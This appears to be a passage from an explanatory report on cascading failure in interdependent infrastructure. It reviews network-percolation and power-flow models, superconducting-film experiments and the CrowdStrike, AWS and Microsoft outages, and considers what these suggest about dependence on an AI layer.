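| Percolation | The matching power node is cut off | The matching communications node is cut off | Less robust |
| Vulnerable | Generators and customers at that node disconnect | The communications node fails | Less robust |
| Intermediate | The control center can't see or control that node | The communications node may fail, with a chance equal to the share of local demand lost | More robust |
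| Ideal | Doesn't arise, since backup power never fails | The communications node keeps working | More robust |

The last column shows results for an initial loss of 5% of the nodes, with each estimate based on 1,000 random disturbances. Korkali and colleagues consider the Vulnerable model unrealistic, because utilities design their systems to avoid such failures and most control equipment has batteries. They also replaced the Polish grid with four artificial networks of the same size. In all four, full coupling under the Intermediate rule made the grid more robust than having no communications.

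The results differ because a link to the communications network can only spread failures in the percolation model, whereas operators in the Intermediate and Ideal models can also use it to stop a cascade. In those two models, this benefit outweighs the added risk.

The preprint *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) also reports that coupling does only slight harm, even in the Vulnerable model, when the measure is the average demand served instead of the chance of serving at least half. It cautions that the DC approximation becomes particularly inaccurate in very large cascades. The simulations are therefore least reliable for the worst disasters.

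An AI control layer would be closer to the Vulnerable model if substations shut down when their AI does, and closer to the Intermediate model if they keep running without it. But even the Intermediate model assumes that the control center's orders are the best available. None of the models includes the possibility that an AI misreads the situation and orders the wrong cuts at many substations at once. The models also start with the same flows on the lines at every value of q. If operators trusted an AI enough to run lines closer to their limits, losing it could leave the grid worse off than if they had never installed it.

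### When interdependence doesn't make collapse abrupt

The other main result of the two-network theory is that interdependent systems collapse suddenly. Other physicists soon disputed this, without using a power-flow model. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, confirmed that interdependent random networks collapse abruptly but found that two fully interdependent lattices collapse continuously, in both two and three dimensions.

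Son and colleagues modeled two coupled lattices that share the same nodes, so each node's two roles are in the same place, but a random share of the links is missing from each lattice separately. Just above the threshold p_c, the working part is proportional to (p − p_c)^β. A larger β means a gentler decline, and β = 0 means an abrupt collapse. In two dimensions, they measured β = 0.172 for the coupled lattices, against 0.139 for a single one. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore shrinks the working part by about 11%, compared with 9% for a single lattice. Both declines are steep, but the coupled lattices' decline is slightly gentler.

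A continuous collapse can still start early. With 60% of the links in place, an average of 2.4 per node, the coupled lattices break up after a random loss of 4% of the nodes, but they withstand a loss of 35% when 90% of the links are in place. The Polish grid also has about 2.4 links per node. Two random networks with that average couldn't function together, since they need 2.4554 links per node.

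Son and colleagues' result is consistent with that of Li, Bashan and colleagues, who found that lattices collapsed abruptly only when dependencies were at least eight steps long. Son and colleagues suggest that real networks may behave more like lattices because they are embedded in space. That is a reasonable guess for a power grid and the control network built alongside it, but a poor one for an AI layer, whose data centers may serve customers hundreds of kilometers away.

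### Links that share load

Some links between networks carry load, such as those through which two neighboring grids can send each other power. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies such links with the sandpile model, in which units of load, called grains, land on random nodes. Each node's capacity equals its number of links. A node that reaches capacity sheds one grain to each neighbor, which may then shed load too.

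One simulation used two networks of 2,000 nodes. Each node had three links inside its own network and, with some probability, one link to the other network. As that probability rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of a cascade that hit more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the other network absorbed some of the load. Above 0.075 the chance rose again, because load came back across the links more easily.

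This optimum applies to large cascades in one network. As links were added, small cascades became more common, and the largest cascades across the two networks combined grew slightly. Brummitt and colleagues attributed that growth to the capacity each new link added, which lets the system hold more load. When they moved existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest combined cascades hardly grew.

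The best number of links may also differ between the two networks. When one had three internal links per node and the other had four, the best p was about 0.05 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so no single value suited both.

Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. Doubling the links to 16 reduced the largest cascades in an individual grid. They acknowledge that their sandpile model doesn't follow the laws of electricity, so the result doesn't justify building more lines. It also doesn't show that a little dependence is good for a system, because the links in this model share load, unlike dependency links. The result is more relevant to data centers that pass requests to one another.

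Korkali and colleagues found no such optimum in between. In all their models, the best coupling was either none or full.

### Which fragments keep power

Recent studies have used real maps, which can be used to test the rule that only the giant component works. *SPARC* maps 20,085 European substations and the 552 buildings that host the continent's Internet exchanges. It links each building to the three nearest substations, on the assumption that a building loses power only if all three do. The map includes 98% of the substations in the Dutch grid operator's registry. For 58 of 61 Dutch buildings, the three linked substations include the one that network operators list as the building's supplier.

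Removing the 5% of substations that lie on the largest number of shortest paths directly cuts power to only 0.1% of exchange sites. But it also splits the grid into 646 fragments, and the final damage depends on which fragments keep power.

| Rule for fragments | Exchange sites without power |
|---|---|
| Only the largest keeps power, as in percolation | 51.7% |
| Those with enough power plants for their full demand keep power | 14.6% |
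| Those with enough for half their demand keep power | 8.8% |

Neither rule alone matches past grid separations. Italy in 2003 and the Iberian Peninsula in 2025 split off as smaller fragments and lost power, as the percolation rule predicts. But when the continental grid split into three parts in 2006, all three kept power. The rule based on power plants correctly predicts the 2006 outcome but fails for Italy because it counts all existing plants, including those that aren't running. Italy today has enough capacity to meet 1.3 times its demand, but when it separated in 2003, its plants were supplying only three quarters of demand.

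The choice of rule also changes which substations to back up first. Under the percolation rule, where only the largest fragment survives, they are near Amsterdam, Warsaw, Bucharest and Madrid. If fragments with enough generation survive, they are near Frankfurt, Paris, Tallinn and Kyiv. An operator who used the percolation rule could therefore spend money on the wrong substations.

The real map also differs from the one-to-one pairing in the basic theory. Just 44 substations are the nearest source of power for half of all exchange sites. Removing the most widely shared 16% of the substations that supply the buildings housing exchange sites cuts power to half of the sites. When the researchers shuffled the sites among the buildings, they had to remove 34% to cut power to half. A model with random pairing would therefore underestimate the damage a well-informed attacker could do.

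*SPARC* leaves out power flow. Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, include it, on a simplified map of the European grid. For each of several levels of carbon emissions, they simulated about 1.1 billion failures of two lines at once. Overloaded lines disconnect until no overloads remain or the grid splits. A fragment then blacks out if its frequency changes by more than 1 hertz per second, and the rate of change is

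50 × ΔP/(2E)

ΔP is the gap between the fragment's generation and its demand in gigawatts, and E is the energy stored in its spinning machines in gigawatt-seconds. With a gap of 10 gigawatts and 500 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the fragment's frequency changes at 0.5 hertz per second and it survives. With the same gap and connectivity but only 200 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency changes at 1.25 hertz per second and the fragment blacks out.

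The transmission lines and their capacities are also the same at every emissions level. Even so, without countermeasures, blackouts that cut off more than 80% of demand become about 100 times as frequent when emissions fall from 58% of the 1990 level to zero. Power travels farther in the zero-emission system, and there are fewer spinning machines to steady the frequency. Titz and colleagues estimate that adding enough stabilizing equipment would cost about 1.1 billion euros a year. The equipment would add no links, so a percolation model would show no benefit.

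The largest fragment of a split power grid isn't always the safest. In low-emission scenarios, a break at Italy's Alpine border can cause a Europe-wide blackout, because the rest of the continent suddenly loses Italian solar power.

The simulated splits often follow the same lines as real ones, including those of 2003, 2006 and 2021. The match with the 2025 Iberian split is weaker evidence for the model, because that blackout began mainly with voltage problems, which the simulation doesn't cover. It supports the model's account of where the grid is weak, but not of how the failure started.

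### Reduced operation and rerouting

Percolation models allow a node only two states, working and failed. Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, add a third state for reduced operation. They used 1.4 million county-level records of US power outages between 2015 and 2023 to identify 21 regions where severe outages keep recurring. They then applied disturbances of matching size and severity to a standard 118-node test grid with a communications network attached.

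The East Coast region covers the most counties, so its scenario starts with ten power nodes in reduced operation. The Gulf Coast and Deep South scenario starts with about seven failed nodes, because outages there were more severe. In the highest-impact scenarios, communications equipment failed at about 2.5 times the rate of power nodes.

Ganbold and colleagues' method and a ranking based on connections alone share 12 of their top 15 nodes, mostly in a different order, although Ganbold and colleagues say the two give different priorities for protection. Some of this overlap results from the simulation's design, which makes failures more likely to start at nodes that lie on many shortest paths. Those nodes also tend to rank high by connections. The outage records are real, but the grid isn't a map of the affected regions, and Ganbold and colleagues don't present the results as predictions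 for any utility.

*Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) used the same kind of dependency model and the same test grid. In its four scenarios, the initial damage hit 68 to 158 pieces of equipment, and the cascade added 18 to 25 more and stopped within three steps. These cascades were far smaller than the total collapse described in the two-network theory. The paper attributes the containment partly to the redundancy it assumed. A grid of 118 nodes is also too small to show whether a much larger system would have a sharp threshold.

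None of these simulations includes an AI layer, but *SPARC* measures where traffic goes when a site fails, and a shared computing service would rely on that rerouting. The researchers withdrew Internet routes from test sites in real data centers and tracked replies from about 405,000 addresses. When one site went offline, a median of two thirds of its traffic moved to the four nearest alternatives. In a simulated grid failure that cut power to four metropolitan areas, between 7% and 40% of each area's addresses moved first to another of the four areas. An AI service that relied on automatic rerouting could likewise send some of its users to a data center that had just lost power.

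### The percolation researchers' reply

Network physicists accept that their models aren't forecasts. Valdez and colleagues write that the models show possible behaviors and mechanisms, and that predicting how a particular system will fail is a job for engineers. They argue that a detailed model has so many parameters that it is very hard to tell which one causes a result.

They also see overloads as a kind of dependency, since a line that fails because another line failed depended on it. The main difference is that the order of failures affects the outcome of an overload cascade but not of a topological one. Detailed models therefore also produce different results from one another. If overloaded lines fail one at a time, blackouts come in all sizes, with large ones rarer than small ones. If they all fail at once, most blackouts are either small or very large.

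Abrupt collapse can occur even in a single network with no dependency links. In one overload model that Valdez and colleagues describe, each node can carry somewhat more than its normal load. As the number of nodes initially removed increases, the network collapses abruptly if this spare capacity is small and continuously if it is large. On a lattice, overloads spread outward from a damaged area at a nearly constant speed, which is higher with less spare capacity. Models of traffic jams show a similar pattern.

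The reply is a fair defense of the theory as a source of hypotheses, but it also rules out using the theory's thresholds as safety limits. Mahabadi and colleagues classed 27 of the 31 infrastructure percolation studies they reviewed as topological, so most of this literature can't show how much load a damaged system could carry.

### Which conclusions survive

The layout of a network still matters in the detailed models. Korkali and colleagues ranked five network types by robustness, using both a simple contagion model and a power-flow model. The two rankings were nearly the same, and lattices and the Polish grid were the most fragile. Titz and colleagues found that bottlenecks and the grid's natural clusters largely determine where the grid splits, but not how severe the blackout is.

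The simulations are also consistent with the prediction that a small initial loss can do much more damage once a network breaks up, but how much more is uncertain. In *SPARC*, changing only the rule for fragments alters the result almost sixfold.

Whether the collapse would be abrupt is less certain. Korkali and colleagues found a gradual decline in their power-flow simulations as the initial damage grew, but they note that averaging over many sudden collapses could produce the same curve. An operator would experience only one of those collapses, so a smooth average does not guarantee a gradual failure.

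More coupling always means more fragility for nodes that stop when their partner stops, but not for all nodes. In the earlier example of a company with 200 substations, the nodes that stop would be the eight with no working substitute for AI control. At the others, losing the AI would reduce the operators' ability to contain a cascade, and the effect would depend on how heavily loaded the lines were at the time.

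## Laboratory experiments with coupled superconductors

Simulations can test a theory's assumptions, but they cannot show that the cascades it predicts happen in physical systems. Testing this on a power grid would mean causing blackouts. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023) point out in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* that researchers could not prove the theory on infrastructure because they cannot control it. Havlin and other physicists at Bar-Ilan University in Israel therefore built a pair of interdependent networks out of a material that they could make fail and recover repeatedly.

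### Two films and an insulator

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance if it is cold enough and the current is small enough. Above its critical temperature or critical current, it becomes an ordinary resistive metal and gives off heat. *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues, 2022) used disordered indium oxide, in which these limits vary from place to place.

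The device consisted of two matching square grids of superconducting film, stacked with a thin layer of aluminum oxide between them. Each grid was 50 nanometers thick and about 0.7 millimeters wide, with 31 strips crossing 31 others and 1,860 segments between the crossings. Aluminum oxide blocks current but conducts heat well, so current within each film represents the connectivity links, and heat passing between the films represents the dependency links. A film has zero resistance only if an unbroken superconducting path crosses it, much as a network in the basic models works only if it has a giant component.

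The researchers first measured each film alone and then sent the same current through both at once. A film without current produces no heat, so powering both films switched on the dependency links without changing the films themselves.

### How a failure spreads

1. As the device warms, a weak segment in film A turns resistive.
2. The current in that segment now produces heat, which crosses the insulator and warms the matching segment in film B.
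3. Warming lowers the current that the segment in B can carry. If it is now over its limit, it turns resistive too.
4. Current in B reroutes and may push another segment, possibly far away, over its limit.
5. That segment heats its counterpart in film A, and the process continues from there.

The model of the experiment gives each segment a critical current of

I_c = I₀(1 − T/T_c)²

where T is the local temperature, T_c is the segment's critical temperature and I₀ is its critical current at absolute zero. In the version that *Nature Physics* published in 2023, Bonamassa and colleagues give averages of 76 microamps and 2.7 kelvin (K) for one of the films. A segment with those values can carry 1.7 microamps at 2.3 K but only 0.9 at 2.4 K, so a tenth of a degree removes almost half its capacity. A total current of 24 microamps, split evenly among 31 rows, puts about 0.8 through each segment.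 At 2.4 K, that leaves little margin for extra heat or rerouted current.

Step 4 is more like an overload in a power grid than percolation. It also lets damage spread, because the two films have their weak segments in different places, and current rerouted in one film can start a failure at a spot where the other film is still intact.

### Smooth apart, abrupt together

On its own, each film lost its superconductivity gradually as it warmed and regained it along the same path as it cooled. A higher current made the change sharper but never abrupt. When both films carried more than about 15 microamps, they switched abruptly and together.

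The heat from a given resistance grows with the square of the current, so 24 microamps produce about 2.6 times as much heat as 15. Raising the current therefore strengthens the coupling and turns a smooth change into an abrupt one, much as raising q does in the models. But a higher current also pushes every segment closer to its limit, which a higher q doesn't do. Measurements on single films help separate the two effects, because the same currents produced no jump in single films.

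At 24 microamps, the films lost superconductivity in two stages as they warmed. The more disordered film had already lost part of its superconductivity below 1.7 K, and at a higher temperature both films jumped to the fully resistive state. If one of two coupled networks weakens gradually, an operator could therefore be wrong to expect the rest of the decline to be gradual.

The films regained superconductivity at a lower temperature than the one at which they lost it, an effect called hysteresis. At 24 microamps, they were measured to regain it at about 1.8 K. Simulations of the same device put the jump at 2.08 K on warming and 1.88 K on cooling. At 2.0 K, the simulated films can therefore be in either state, depending on their history. Films that start out superconducting stay that way because they produce almost no heat, while films that start out resistive keep one another too warm to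 become superconducting.

The basic percolation models have no such gap because they remove nodes and never restore them. If infrastructures behaved like the films, reversing the damage that triggered a collapse would not be enough to end it. Danziger and Barabási's "catch 22" is a similar trap. A simplified version of the theory predicts that, above a certain current, films that start out resistive would stay resistive even at absolute zero, but Bonamassa and colleagues did not observe this.

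### Sample size and the slow stage

In 2024, Gross and colleagues held the temperature fixed, varied the current and compared coupled samples of different sizes, including grids with 416 segments on a side. The smallest samples changed smoothly and without hysteresis, as a single film does, because they produced too little heat to couple strongly. The larger ones changed abruptly, and the first device, with 1,860 segments per film, was already large enough to do so.

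Coupling in the films grew with the size of the system because every resistive segment added to the heat. Dependence on an AI layer might also grow with the layer's size, for example if operators stopped training staff for manual work once most sites used AI. A pilot project in one city would then understate q for the whole country. This is only an analogy, and the experiments give no evidence that dependence on AI would grow in this way.

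The larger samples also showed the slow stage that theory predicts before an abrupt change. Close to the threshold, the resistance stayed nearly constant for up to thousands of seconds, then fell suddenly to zero. Heat vibrations act within about a millionth of a second, so a plateau of 1,000 seconds lasts about a billion times as long. During the plateau, each segment that switched caused about one other to switch. Gross and colleagues inferred this ratio from successive changes in resistance rather than by counting segments.

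These measurements followed the films as they became superconducting again, whereas a collapsing infrastructure corresponds to films losing superconductivity. Gross and colleagues expect the same process in that direction, but the evidence for it comes from simulations, which differ somewhat from the theory. In simulations by Bonamassa and colleagues, quadrupling the distance past the threshold shortens the plateau on warming by a factor of about 2.5, while the theory predicts a factor of 2.

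### The same jump in a single film

The first experiment did not show whether the second network or the extra heat caused the jump, because sending current through both films adds both. Sallem, Yadid and colleagues (2025), in *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems*, found that a single film also switches abruptly, with hysteresis and a long plateau, if the current is high enough. A single film needs more current than a pair because fewer segments produce heat.

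To test whether heat was responsible, they made two single-film samples side by side, one on glass and one on silicon, and measured them at the same time. At 2 K, silicon conducts heat about 50,000 times as well as glass, so it carries heat away from the film much faster. If heat caused the jump, the film on glass should need less current to jump, and it did.

| Current (microamps) | Film on glass | Film on silicon |
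|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth | Smooth |
| 100 | Abrupt | Smooth |
| 170 | Abrupt | Abrupt |

The material under the film had a larger effect on recovery than on failure. The films on glass and silicon lost their superconductivity at similar temperatures, but the film on glass had to be colder than the one on silicon to regain it. A superconducting film produces hardly any heat until it starts to fail, so the glass has little heat to retain before then.

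Sallem and colleagues also mapped the current in a grid made of niobium, a different superconductor. At a low current, the current followed a complicated pattern of paths as the grid cooled and its resistance gradually disappeared. At ten times that current, the grid switched abruptly and the maps showed no such intermediate pattern.

An abrupt collapse therefore requires a second kind of interaction, which can occur within a single network. For an AI layer, one candidate is the work that data centers pass to one another when a site fails.

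### From films to infrastructure

The experiments show that a cascade driven by two kinds of interaction can occur in a physical material and can make a smooth change abrupt. They are weaker evidence for network theory in particular, because strong self-heating can cause jumps and hysteresis by itself, and physicists had already studied self-heating in superconductors for decades.

The detailed measurements are a better test. As the films approach the jump on the way back to superconductivity, their resistance follows the square root of the distance to the threshold, and the length of the plateau grows as the cube root of the number of segments. Both rules match the theory of two coupled networks. But such square roots appear near many thresholds where a stable state disappears, so other models could pass the same test. All three experimental studies come from overlapping teams at Bar-Ilan,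 so a replication by another laboratory would strengthen the evidence.

The film experiments can't confirm the percolation thresholds. Researchers changed the temperature or current of a whole film instead of removing random segments, and they measured resistance instead of the size of a giant component. The thresholds they found are in kelvin or microamps, which the experiments give no way to convert into a surviving fraction such as 0.614.

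Bar-Ilan University describes the device as a physical analogy to the networks in the Italian blackout. The analogy is weakest for the dependency links, because a segment fails when heat reaches it, which is more like an overload than like a server losing the electricity it needs. Segments also have no equivalent to the backups available to a company that buys an AI service, such as a contract with a second supplier or staff who can do the work by hand. A segment recovers as soon as it is cool enough, whereas damaged equipment needs repairs.

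The arrangement is also much simpler than an AI layer with four dependents. Each film heats the other, so the experiments don't test one-way dependence, rings of networks or the position of a hub. Adding films would be difficult because accidental electrical contact between layers is already a major cause of failure in two-film devices.

The experiments also have no control center to watch for hot segments and cut the current, which could prevent some of the jumps. In Korkali and colleagues' simulations of the Polish grid, a response of that kind was enough to make coupling helpful instead of harmful, so leaving it out could reverse the result.

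The simplest network models can be wrong about distance, even for superconductors. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) simulated films in which heat travels a limited distance r. Several predictions from the lattice models held. The change is smooth when r is short, starts in small patches that spread when r is intermediate, and involves segments switching all over the film when r is long.

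In the lattice models, a dependency link is equally strong at any length, while heat weakens as it spreads. If r increases tenfold, the segments closest to a hot spot receive roughly a hundredth as much heat. Two simulated films with very long-range heating therefore stayed superconducting up to a slightly higher temperature than films whose heat didn't spread along the film, which is the opposite of the pattern in lattices. Yadid and colleagues stress that the effect is modest and that they have shown it for only one setup.

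The better of the two models for an AI layer depends on what travels between sites. Displaced computing work is like heat, because it harms each data center less when more of them share it. A customer that can use only one particular data center is closer to the lattice models, because it loses the whole service when that data center fails, however far away it is.

The lattice models predict that a hole above a critical size will spread until it destroys the whole lattice, which could also be tested in films. In their 2023 overview, Gross and colleagues proposed heating one small spot to see whether the damage stays there or spreads through the whole device. At the time, nobody had observed such a collapse in a physical system, and experiments had not yet explored the intermediate dependency lengths where the theory predicts it.

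## Observed failures: cloud and software outages across sectors

Unlike the superconducting films, companies and public services have backups, and an outage at a supplier that many of them share tests how well those backups work. The outage resembles an unplanned experiment. When the hub stops, its users either stop with it or carry on, and organizations with a different supplier serve as a rough comparison group. The outage also shows which organizations can't work without a system, which surveys of who has one don't measure.

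Three recent outages, none of which began in an AI system, are large and well documented enough to be useful. In October 2025 and November 2026, services run by Amazon and Microsoft became unavailable. In July 2024, millions of separate computers crashed because they received the same faulty file from the security company CrowdStrike.

### Amazon, October 2025

The Amazon outage began in the Northern Virginia region with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB's network address by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how DynamoDB's DNS entry became blank.

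A program called the Planner regularly produced plans for which machines should receive requests. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, wrote those plans into the address records. AWS ran the copies in three separate zones so that the loss of one wouldn't matter. Late on October 19, two of the copies conflicted.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusual delays.
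2. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan to all the records and began its routine deletion of old plans.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. The second Enactor's cleanup deleted that old plan, which left the database with no addresses at all.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to make the repair by hand. Running three copies protected AWS against the loss of one, but it also made this conflict possible.

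AWS describes three periods of impact. Times are Pacific.

| What failed | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the database | 11:48 p.m.–2:40 a.m. | 2 h 52 min |
| Launches of new servers | 2:25–10:36 a.m., with some connection problems until 1:50 p.m. | 8 h 11 min |
| Some load balancers, which divide requests among servers | 5:30 a.m.–2:09 p.m. | 8 h 39 min |

Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the address records by 2:25 a.m. The event lasted until 2:20 p.m., so about 82% of it came after they had fixed the original fault.

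Backlogs explain most of the delay. The system AWS uses to manage its physical servers has to renew a "lease" on each one every few minutes, and it needs the database to do so. While the database was unreachable, leases ran out, and AWS can't start a customer's new server on a machine without a lease. When the database returned, so many machines needed leases that attempts timed out before the system could complete them, and the retries went back into the queue. For example, a hypothetical system that renews 1,000 leases a minute and abandons requests after 10 minutes could clear a queue of 5,000, but most requests in a queue of 50,000 would expire before their turn.

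AWS calls this state "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were in place by 5:28 a.m.

The new servers also needed network settings, which were backlogged too. Some servers went into service before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks failed even where the equipment was fine. The load balancers repeatedly removed that equipment and returned it after the next successful check. This overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Turning off the failover at 9:36 a.m. solved the connection errors. The CSIRO researchers had described how AI systems guarding neighboring equipment might amplify a disturbance, and conventional software did something similar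 here.

Servers that customers had started before the outage kept running throughout, so a company could continue as normal if it had enough of them and did not need the regional database. The outage disrupted companies that started extra servers each morning to meet demand.

The outage also affected other regions. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, couldn't run queries in any region because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's support center switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because a system holding account information sent it invalid responses. AWS had designed the center to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but not if its responses were invalid. A fallback that takes over only when an AI system stops responding would have the same weakness.

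AWS's account doesn't list its customers' industries, but news reports at the time described problems at Lloyds Bank, the payment app Venmo, the messaging service Signal and Britain's tax authority, among many others.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for attacks, and many large organizations install it on nearly all of their machines. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent Windows computers a file describing what to look for. The file made the program try to read a 21st value when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. The program loads early when a computer starts, so many of the machines crashed again each time they restarted.

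CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, had crashed. This was a common-mode failure because the file crashed each computer directly, rather than one computer's crash causing another's. Some customers had deliberately kept their most important computers on an older version of the program, but that setting didn't apply to this kind of file, so their test and critical machines received it together. CrowdStrike later began to release such files in stages.

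Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers, because many crashed before they could download a correction. Staff often had to start each one in a special mode, delete the file and, if the disk was encrypted, type a long recovery key. At 15 minutes per machine, 8.5 million repairs would take 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. CrowdStrike said 97% of its Windows installations were back online by July 25, six days after the crash.

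The insurer Parametrix estimated that the crash disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although it affected only 1% of machines. A random loss of 1% would be harmless in almost all the network models, but this loss was not random, because customers of an expensive security product tend to be large organizations whose computers do important work. The number of machines affected therefore understates dependence, unlike the number of firms that use AI, which tends to overstate it.

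Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most other US airlines recovered within a day or two. Delta's crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the backlog of changes even after the computers worked again. The same fault therefore caused very different losses within one industry, largely because of how each airline recovered.

### Microsoft, November 2026

Every connection to Exchange Online, which handles email for Microsoft 365, must pass through a set of gateway servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage of November 12 to a hidden Windows defect that made these servers unresponsive under heavy load. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect came from a July update. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores, where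 the defect does less harm.

Some of the gateway's capacity was then out of service, while traffic from the messaging service Teams had shifted to it and the North American working day was at its busiest. Microsoft says the gateway would normally have coped with all three conditions.

The missing capacity was nearly 14% of the total, so each remaining server carried about 16% more traffic even before the Teams traffic arrived. When a server froze, its share moved to the others. With half the servers down, the rest would face twice their normal load, and with 80% down, five times. More than 80% stopped responding in under two hours. The servers failed in the same way as the three power lines in the earlier example, which overload in turn, except that every server belonged to one hub. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that barriers meant to keep a failure within one region did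 not contain this one.

Waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they restarted, which slowed recovery much as it had at Amazon. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change were no help, because the faulty change was months old. Fifteen hours after the trouble started, at 07:20 UTC on November 13, engineers began to install a corrected version. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarizes the final report, gives the duration of the impact as 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 UTC the next day. Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours after the impact ended.

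Microsoft's explanation changed during its investigation. While restoring service, it blamed an issue introduced during a network capacity upgrade, according to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026). Three days after the outage began, Microsoft said in a preliminary report that an unrelated problem had reduced capacity. In its final report, on November 20, it attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. These accounts may be compatible, but a database of outages compiled from first-week news would list a different cause from the one in the final report.

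Nobody has published the number of people who lost access. Microsoft has more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions to the service, and the tracking site Downdetector recorded hundreds of thousands of complaints from over 70 countries. Even a million complaints would be only 0.2% of subscriptions. Complaints can show when an outage starts and where it spreads, but not what share of users it affects.

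AI companies were among the users. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*, reports that both ChatGPT and Claude had problems with their Microsoft 365 connectors, which link the chatbots to a customer's Microsoft account. Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, also had trouble. In this outage, AI therefore depended on the hub. An AI layer that took in orders or fault reports by email would have stopped receiving them even though its models and data centers still worked. A model of such a layer should therefore include incoming data among its dependencies, along with electricity and network connections.

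### What stopped and what continued

The table below combines the companies' accounts with statements from organizations that used their services. Many of the statements about the Microsoft outage come from ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). *Microsoft Says Services Fully Restored After Outage Roiled World* (Day, Anderson and Constantz, 2026) reports the delayed results and, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, the rescheduled procedures. Few users gave their own outage times, so the Microsoft rows use the length of the whole outage as an upper limit on the disruption to email.

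| Outage | Sector | Stopped or slowed | Continued | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud computing | Launches of new servers in one region | Servers already running | 14 hours |
| Amazon | Call centers that use Amazon Connect | Calls failed and some staff couldn't sign in | Most functions for about four hours in the middle | 13 hours |
| CrowdStrike | Airlines | About 7,000 Delta flights | Airlines without the software, such as Southwest | 5 days at Delta |
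| CrowdStrike | Health care | Appointments and records at many English family doctors | Emergency phone line | About a day, then a backlog |
| Microsoft | Health care | Email at Unity Health Toronto and some procedures in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) | Patient care at Unity | Up to 24 hours |
| Microsoft | Courts | UK Supreme Court's email and a trial in Manchester | The Supreme Court's online portal | Up to 24 hours |
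| Microsoft | Police | Online crime reports in Britain | Urgent reports by phone | Up to 24 hours |
| Microsoft | City government | Staff email in Austin, with delays in Baltimore | Baltimore's other services | Up to 24 hours |
| Microsoft | Company reporting | Results from Richemont and Workhorse | – | Up to 24 hours for email |
| Microsoft | AI services | Links from ChatGPT and Claude to Microsoft 365 | Presumably, work that didn't use those links | Up to 24 hours |

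In the Microsoft outage, most of these organizations lost a way to communicate but kept their main service. If a hospital can treat patients without email, it has no dependency link to Exchange in the sense of the network models. The police forces had a second support, the telephone, which did not run through the failed gateway. Exchange Online had no substitute for the gateway, and Office Watch reports that the service can't switch to another one "for scale reasons."

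Email also tolerates delay better than most services. Microsoft gave incoming messages extra time to be delivered, so they arrived late instead of bouncing. Losing a payment system or an air traffic network for the same 24 hours would do far more harm. Organizations also have a reason to sound reassuring in public, and Unity's statement that care was unaffected came on the first day, before its staff had dealt with the outage for long.

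### Loss estimates

Insurers and risk analysts have estimated the cost of all three outages. CyberCube models cyber risk for insurers, Morningstar DBRS rates their credit, and Acrisure is an insurance broker.

| Outage | Insured losses | Wider losses |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $400 million–$1.5 billion (CyberCube) | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft (Parametrix) |
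| Amazon, 2025 | $38–581 million (CyberCube) | $500–650 million for US companies (Parametrix) |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Most likely under $100 million (CyberCube), $300–500 million (Morningstar DBRS), $700 million (Acrisure) | – |

*Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collects the Microsoft figures. CyberCube also gave a conservative upper limit of $350 million, half of Acrisure's estimate. For the Amazon outage, the top of CyberCube's range is 15 times the bottom. These estimates are precise enough to rank the CrowdStrike crash above the other two, but not to reliably rank Amazon's outage against Microsoft's.

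The number of users is a poor guide to the cost of an outage. Microsoft's service has over 450 million subscriptions and CrowdStrike's file crashed 8.5 million devices, yet the CrowdStrike crash probably cost insurers more than the Microsoft outage. Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage* gives CyberCube's explanation that email is "not in the critical transaction path of most businesses" and that companies easily found other ways to communicate. There is no such easy alternative when a check-in desk crashes. Parametrix estimates that health care ($1.94 billion), banking ($1.15 billion) and airlines ($860 million) accounted for almost three quarters of the losses from the CrowdStrike crash.

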